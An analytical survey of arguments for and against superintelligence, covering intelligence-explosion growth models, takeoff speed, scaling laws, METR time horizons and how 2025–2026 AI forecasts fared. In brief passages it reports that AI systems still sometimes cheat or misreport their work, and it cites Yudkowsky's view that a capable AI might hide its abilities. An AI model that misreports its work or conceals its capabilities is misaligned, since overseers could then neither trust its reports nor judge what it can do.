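Some mathematical limits apply to every mind. For some problems, every known method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors keep growing. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise give only about twenty more days of useful prediction.

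These limits rule out an all-knowing AI, but they apply to people too. Nobody has worked out perfect play in Go, but a player only needs to play better than the opponent to win. A pilot can fly through turbulence by correcting the plane's course, without predicting every gust. Something limited can still overwhelm our defenses, as a supernova's finite heat would overwhelm a fireproof suit. MIRI calls the inference from "limited" to "safe" the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy.

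People are also already near the limit at some tasks. No superintelligence could beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. If much of war or politics were like that, or depended mainly on chance, even a very large advantage in intelligence would help little. So hardness and chaos limit practical gains to different degrees in different fields, and critics who rely on them have to say which fields they mean.

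### Can machines model a mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot reach even the human level. They regard human intelligence as an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and hold that no mathematics can model such systems well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible on computers, and the feasibility premise fails for every method now in use.

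Chalmers had already answered related objections from the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replied that both views still allow the brain to be a mechanical system. If it is, people might build a machine that uses the same kind of process, even if that machine is not an ordinary computer.

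A second reply is that building a mind may not require a model of one. Evolution produced brains without any theory of them, and AlphaGo Zero does not imitate the brain of a Go master. Building a system with abilities like a person's is also easier than predicting what a particular person will do next. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no trainable system can have the abilities in question, however it works inside, and the difficulty of modelling brains does not show that. Chalmers leaves open the possibility that something nonphysical in the mind affects behaviour and that nobody can reproduce it, but he sees little evidence for this.

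### Are humans already at the top?

Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that natural intelligence has two ceilings. Most animals stay below the first because cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, which makes their groups unstable. Humans passed it with language and complex brains, and shared ideas then let them live in groups of thousands or millions. According to Miles, culture now determines how such groups behave, natural selection no longer favours greater intelligence, and no species anywhere will evolve to be cleverer than humans.

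The claim about natural selection is doubtful, since selection continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children people have. Even if it is correct, it only explains why evolution would stop at our level. Engineers can keep improving a machine after natural selection has stopped raising intelligence. Miles restricts his claim to what evolves naturally, although his title suggests an absolute limit, and he regards advanced AI as a possible danger. His account fits Bostrom's, because both imply that our intelligence stopped rising at about the point where civilisation began, for reasons unrelated to any limit on how intelligent something can be.

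Chollet has a different reason for thinking that human intelligence is near the limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that in 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills at unknown tasks. This efficiency has a maximum, since no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from tools such as notebooks and databases.

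Towell answers that writing information in a notebook doesn't let anyone think about all of it at once. People can hold only about seven items in mind, so they may miss a pattern that depends on hundreds of variables together, even if every variable is written down. His example is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interacting parts. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is also a tool that people use. That reply works as long as people direct the tool and decide what to do with its results. If AI takes over those jobs too, a limit on human learning no longer limits what the whole system can do.

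### A thousand fast copies of an expert

Even if no AI could ever think better than a leading human expert, the owners of an expert-level AI could run a thousand copies of it, each at a hundred times human speed. In one year, without stopping to sleep, the copies would do 100,000 years of expert thinking. Bostrom considers human brain power arguably the main factor limiting the pace of civilisation, so this much extra thinking might change the world a great deal.

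Progress would not speed up by the same factor, because research also involves waiting. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project's time and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

In its reply to Chollet, MIRI imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and guesses that the field might advance fifty times faster. By this formula, a fiftyfold gain implies that waiting takes up about 2% of the work. If waiting took up 20%, the gain would be about fivefold, and at 50% it would be only twofold. Software research, where experiments run on computers, would therefore gain much more than medicine. Copies could reduce the problem by working on many projects at once, but running a thousand experiments at the same time would also require a thousand sets of equipment.

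Extra minds may also add less than extra speed. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* used lists of important discoveries to estimate that advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, while others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

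Copies of one AI might avoid some of the organisational trouble. Bostrom calls a group of near-identical programs with a shared goal a "copy clan", and thinks it would not have the conflicts of purpose that slow down human institutions. But the copies would share the original's blind spots, and they would run out of easy discoveries just as people do. Bostrom thinks such a group could not solve some problems at all, because they require a new way of thinking and cannot be split into parts that its members can solve and check separately. If the quality of intelligence had a ceiling near the human level, those problems would remain unsolved, but human opponents could not solve them either and would have far less thinking time for everything else.

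## Could AI improve itself to far beyond human ability?

Copies of an expert-level AI could do a great deal of research, including research on AI. If that research produced a better AI, which then did AI research better or faster, the process might continue until AI was far beyond human ability. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the best-known route from human-level AI to superintelligence.

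In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good assumes the ultraintelligent machine already exists, so his argument doesn't explain how to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. He also leaves open how large each improvement would be. Suppose the machine builds a successor that is 10% better, which builds one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that many people have questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he treats the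 returns on improving a mind as an open problem.

### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom turned the question into an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so how fast the AI improves depends on how these two quantities change. Bostrom expects effort to rise, because a promising AI attracts money and people and later does much of the work itself. His term "crossover" means the point at which the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He also thinks recalcitrance could be low at around the human level, since the AI's owners might be able to improve it by buying more computers or letting it read a large library.

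In his worked example, an AI's capability *I* doubles every 18 months while people supply a constant amount of effort. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises, so Bostrom sets recalcitrance proportional to 1/*I*. At the crossover the AI contributes as much effort as people do. If we call each contribution 1, total effort is 1 + *I*, and

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*(1 + *I*), with *I* = 1 at the start and *a* = ln 2 / 18 per month

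The solution is

*I* / (1 + *I*) = ½ × 2^(*t*/18)

The left side equals ⅔ when capability reaches 2, after about 7.5 months. Capability reaches 4 after 12.2 months and 8 after 14.9. The left side is below 1 for any finite *I*, but the right side reaches 1 at 18 months, so capability goes to infinity then. People working alone would only have doubled it in those 18 months.

Bostrom meant this as an illustration and expected physical limits to end the pattern before then. The result depends heavily on his assumption about recalcitrance.

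### Slowing, exponential and explosive growth

Suppose the AI does all the work, its effort grows as *I*^*p*, and recalcitrance grows as *I*^*q*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*m*, where *m* = *p* − *q*

and each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − *m*) times as long as the one before.

| Exponent *m* | Growth | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times as long |
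| ½ | Quadratic | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 1½ | Explosive | 0.7 times as long |
| 2 | Explosive | Half as long |

If *m* is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Bostrom's example has *p* = 1 and *q* = −1, so *m* is 2 once the AI's own effort dominates. With constant recalcitrance, *m* would be 1 and growth would be exponential.

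*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) instead assumes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Then *m* is 0, growth is linear, and there is no explosion. Benthall expects something like this because much of intelligence is prediction, and an AI can't predict better than perfect reasoning from its data would allow. To improve past that point, it needs faster hardware or better data, which it can't get by rewriting its own code. This limit is real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far present systems are from it.

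A power of *I* is also only one possible formula. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if d*I*/d*t* = *I* log *I*, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. He thinks the more important omission is the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. AI improves in steps, such as training a new model. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each step adds.

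Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show what infinite growth would require. In it, AI researchers run on computer chips and take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and after four years their speed is infinite. This works only if designing and manufacturing a new chip eventually takes less than a second. Ord finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast exponential rate, and flatten out near some limit.

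The argument for superintelligence is only slightly weaker if AI capability cannot grow to infinity. An AI that doubled its capability every three months would still improve sixteenfold in a year. The argument depends mainly on how many times capability can double before progress stalls.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The most detailed philosophical criticism comes from Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may get close to human intelligence. He gives five reasons for doubting the growth:

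1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and growth of this kind rarely lasts. A well-known 1960 model of world population had it reaching infinity by 2026.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace of Moore's law, a doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by spending far more on research.
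3. One bottleneck can hold back a whole process, as waiting time does in research. Better hardware, for example, requires mining and construction, which AI is unlikely to speed up a thousandfold.
4. Physical limits get in the way. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

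Thorstad then examines how Chalmers and Bostrom defend the growth assumption. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he notes that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

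Thorstad argues that most of the sources of rapid improvement Bostrom suggests are either ordinary or speculative. Reading the Library of Congress would help an AI, but humanity already has access to it. A single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Bostrom gives no evidence that it will. Bostrom's worked example also assumes that hardware improved under constant research effort, when that effort rose eighteen-fold.

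### Diminishing returns are not enough to stop an explosion

The eighteen-fold figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than it appears to. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law multiplied hardware capacity by about three million between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling of capacity took only about 14% more effort than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their number would have doubled each time too, growing much faster than the difficulty did. In the equation above, *m* would be about 1.8 instead of Bostrom's 2, which still gives explosive growth.

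This calculation treats hardware capacity as a measure of research ability, an assumption Thorstad disputes in his fifth reason. But his evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings, which rank chess and Go players, are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The pace of self-improvement depends on how much a better AI speeds up AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

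Economists' growth models support the same reply. Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that output can grow explosively even when ideas become steadily harder to find, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and that the proceeds can buy more AI workers. More workers find more ideas, which raises output and pays for more workers. Human populations don't grow in proportion to research budgets, which helps explain why past discoveries didn't start the same loop.

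Rapid economic growth is different from superintelligence, however, and Thorstad treats claims about growth as a separate and weaker hypothesis. He argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have to provide strong evidence for it, and a model showing that it could happen is not yet strong evidence. He does not say that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible.

### How large are the returns to AI research?

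Researchers have recently tried to measure the returns, mostly for software, because developers can use a better program at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. A software intelligence explosion would happen on a roughly fixed stock of computers. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has developed several of the models with co-authors.

A common version starts from an economic model of research. *A* measures the quality of AI software, and *L* is the amount of research labour:

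d*A*/d*t* = *cL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *λ* reflects how much extra researchers help, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and *A* measures how efficiently it uses computers. Doubling *A* then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Progress accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

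In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast software would improve if AI R&D were fully automated and there were no other bottlenecks. The central estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half.

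A *λ* of 1.40 looks odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually take *λ* to be at most 1, since larger groups duplicate one another's work. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years. The estimate of *r* may also be too high, which would matter more. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

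Other errors may push the estimate in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by paper authorship, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out the improvements developers make after a model's main training run. Nobody knows how to convert an increase in an AI's ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers, since a thousand mediocre scientists may not replace one brilliant one.

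Even if *r* is below 1, a large increase in the number of researchers could bring rapid progress for a while before diminishing returns slow it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, if such AI cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

A software explosion might also produce very efficient AI without producing superintelligence. Ord notes that the usual model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows but not necessarily their ability. Current training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In fields without such a check, even unlimited computing power might not take today's methods far past the human level. However, AI researchers could choose to work on ability as well as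 efficiency, so Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound.

### Would computing power hold research back?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If millions of AI researchers have to share the same computers, many may spend their time waiting.

Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Suppose research output is

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

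where *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. When both are 1, output is 1. With nine times the labour, output is 1.8, and with unlimited labour it is only 2. In this example labour is a poor substitute for computing power. If it were a good enough substitute, because careful thought could make up for missing experiments, output could keep growing.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can substitute for computing power, but two versions of its model produce opposite results. In the baseline version, labour substitutes well, so a software explosion remains possible. In the version that accounts for the scale of frontier experiments, labour substitutes poorly, and a software explosion cannot happen.

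The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. If every serious test has to grow along with the largest training runs, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute a given experiment needs but make frontier models larger in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that settling the question will take more data.

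Time is a further constraint, since a frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers can improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows. Faster progress in hardware would partly ease the constraint. Davidson and co-authors found in 2026 that if automation advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware, explosive growth could in principle occur even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

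### What AI already does in AI research

Anthropic reports that AI's share of the code it approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI and Google, AI now assists with nearly all technical work. AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. In 2023 it could complete research tasks that were seconds long, and it can now complete tasks that are hours or days long.

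Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, also report that AI still sometimes cheats or misreports its work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for a software explosion but are probably getting close.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster AI progresses as a result. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates why. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff search the web for only a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working time, so the improvement saves them about 0.05% of that time. This feedback loop is very weak. It becomes strong only when a company's own products do most of the work of improving those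 products. AI companies are much closer to that point than Google was in 2014. The 26% figure is a better indication of how close they are than the 80% figure, because it covers whole pieces of research work.

### How fast would the takeoff be?

Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

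People who took AI risk seriously had been arguing about this for years before his book. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it online, in what became known as the "Foom debate". Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could improve itself very rapidly. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but doubted that one project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that many tools help to make better tools, and that these hadn't led to runaway improvement. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed using computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools.

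Grace also doubted Bostrom's argument. She divided it into ten steps and thought the weakest was the claim that fast progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or soon lead to the crossover. A commenter on her post questioned the idea of an AI that reaches human level and then leaps ahead by reading the internet, asking why its developers wouldn't have had it read the internet already. The development of language models has since supported the commenter's point. Developers trained them on vast amounts of online text long before the models could do a researcher's job, which mostly used up that source of sudden improvement.

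Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defended a slow takeoff, though one that would still be very fast by historical standards. In 2018 he proposed that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, somewhat less capable AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, and people would see the change coming. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that regulators might keep useful AI such as self-driving cars off the market until it was too late for it to affect the economy, and that a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities.

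More recent accounts tend to fall between the extremes. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as compressing years of progress into months or less. Their worked example takes a year and a half to reach a tenfold speed-up, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a paper on the recent philosophical criticism, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's capabilities in a short time by enough to matter for safety.

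Takeoff speed affects how far one project might pull ahead of its rivals. But Hanson rejected a sudden local explosion and Christiano expected years of visible change, and both still expected machines to surpass people. Takeoff speed therefore looks like part of the argument's protective belt, the assumptions that can be revised without giving up its core. Thorstad's objections count heavily against a takeoff that takes days, and less against one that takes decades.

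## What the progress of language models shows about superintelligence

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train it further by rewarding good answers and give it tools, such as a computer to run code on. The best language models could write a few plausible paragraphs in 2019, and in 2026 they solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

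The feasibility premise alone doesn't specify a date or a design, so it would have been equally compatible with no progress before 2100. The progress of language models can confirm it in Lakatos's sense only if someone combined it with other assumptions, derived a definite prediction, and published that prediction before the result was known. Predictions of what AI would be able to do by a given year have differed greatly in accuracy from predictions of how researchers would build it.

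### Predictions of ability

The first dated prediction of superintelligence failed. In the 1965 paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Later defenders kept the premise but predicted later dates.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Both predictions relied heavily on the growth of computing power. Bostrom was more cautious. In his book he cited surveys in which the median expert gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040, but he thought the experts put too little weight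 on much later dates.

Kurzweil's date and Legg's 50% date have not passed yet, but they look far more reasonable now than they did in 2011. This gives their forecasts some credibility, because both men stated the trend they were relying on, and that trend continued. That credibility is limited, because Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating to computers, and when many people publish dates over sixty years, a few will turn out well by luck.

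Bostrom thought that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would either already have an AI that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to having one. By 2023 language models could discuss almost any text, but still failed at software tasks that take a professional an hour. Bostrom was right only if several years count as very close, or if the models of 2023 did not really understand what they read.

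In a small bet in early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had rated this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so it is modest evidence for his view of how suddenly AI improves. It doesn't help settle whether superintelligence is possible, because both men believe people can build it.

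### Predictions of method

Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how to build intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. Bostrom described several routes, including brain emulation and genetic enhancement, and argued that having many routes made it more likely that at least one would succeed. He correctly expected the ability to learn to be central to any generally intelligent machine, but he did not single out text prediction. Yudkowsky was further off. In 2008 blog posts, he criticised the hope of getting AI from neural networks that their builders didn't understand, and he expected progress to come from insight into how intelligence works. Developers have since built very capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly.

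The successful prediction of method came from people who were training the models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in 2020 how a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, depends on the computing power used in training. When data and model size are not bottlenecks,

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is computing power. Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The improvement is slow, but it is regular enough to extrapolate. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

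This was a novel prediction in the strict sense, because the curve was fitted without GPT-4's loss. But the curve predicts only loss, and no formula converts a slightly lower loss into the ability to prove a theorem. Expecting such abilities to follow from lower loss was a bet, which the writer Gwern Branwen made publicly in 2020, arguing that simple neural networks might reach human-level AI mostly by getting bigger.

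Kaplan and colleagues didn't derive their scaling laws from the argument for AI catastrophe, although several of them took AI risk seriously and later helped found Anthropic. Most defenders of that argument turned to language models as the likely route to superintelligence only once the models had begun to work, so they mostly fitted their account of the method to known facts. Because the premise that superintelligence is feasible never depended on a particular method, this change didn't affect it, and the success of the scaling laws supports it only indirectly.

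### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, expresses an AI's ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed experts on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success to the experts' time. The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

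where *t* is the time an expert needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not endurance. The AI itself may finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, more than three working days, and found it doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable.

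Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or longer. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of its human times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore better established than the length of the horizons, though it could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

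The same proportional increase in how long a task takes humans can mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons therefore required little improvement in ability, and the growth since 2025 reflects larger gains in ability than the same number of doublings did before.

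### How recent forecasts did

Forecasts from the last two years are more precise than Kurzweil's, and many can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of them, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

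In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems with known answers. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a competitive programming test he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before then. He thinks his forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and he set them halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment, and that forecast was correct.

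Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection gives a different result. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public predictions, had counted one success and four failures by August 2026. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. AI's share of the code at Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026, which fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen months.

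People who expected fast progress have also overshot. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, which models didn't reach. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66), and guessed more than 100 hours instead. November's figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, though METR had made its tasks harder by then.

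In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose members accept the argument for AI catastrophe, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that made risky, dated predictions. These came fairly close. By Todd's account, events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But the predictions concern timing. If AI had progressed at a tenth of that speed, the project's members would have had to revise the scenario, but they could have kept the feasibility premise.

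### The mathematical results of 2026

Almost nobody predicted the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a result of this kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

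Unlike FrontierMath problems, open problems had no known answer, so no model could have found one in its training data. The results on open problems therefore refute the claim that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. They also weaken the idea of a general limit at the human level, because AI passed that level in mathematics, one of the most demanding intellectual fields.

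The results also changed the mind of at least one sceptic, the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) drops that reason because AI now solves important open problems, and he judges AI forecasters to be close to human performance.

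Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can often check a proof. Automatic checking helps with reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt a task many times and strengthen whatever led to success. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics.

### Judgement and ordinary work

METR has begun to test research skills that are harder to check. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs of one recent model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below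 the bar". There are only a few such tasks, so a trend is hard to estimate.

The results from real jobs are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its 2025 goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both defined the goal and measured whether it had been met. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports more detailed figures that OpenAI released two months later. Its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed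 at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks were vague or impossible from the start. This may explain some of the gap, but a correction would have to be very large to close it. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which is a bigger problem for forecasts of imminent superintelligence than its current size, because a constant gap would only push back the predicted dates.

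In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Suppose a whole project speeds up by 30% when its coding becomes 2.8 times as fast. By the formula for waiting time in research, coding would then be only about 36% of the work. The rest would be jobs such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and persuading people to use it. The result therefore shows how much of the work AI had not sped up, rather than that AI codes badly.

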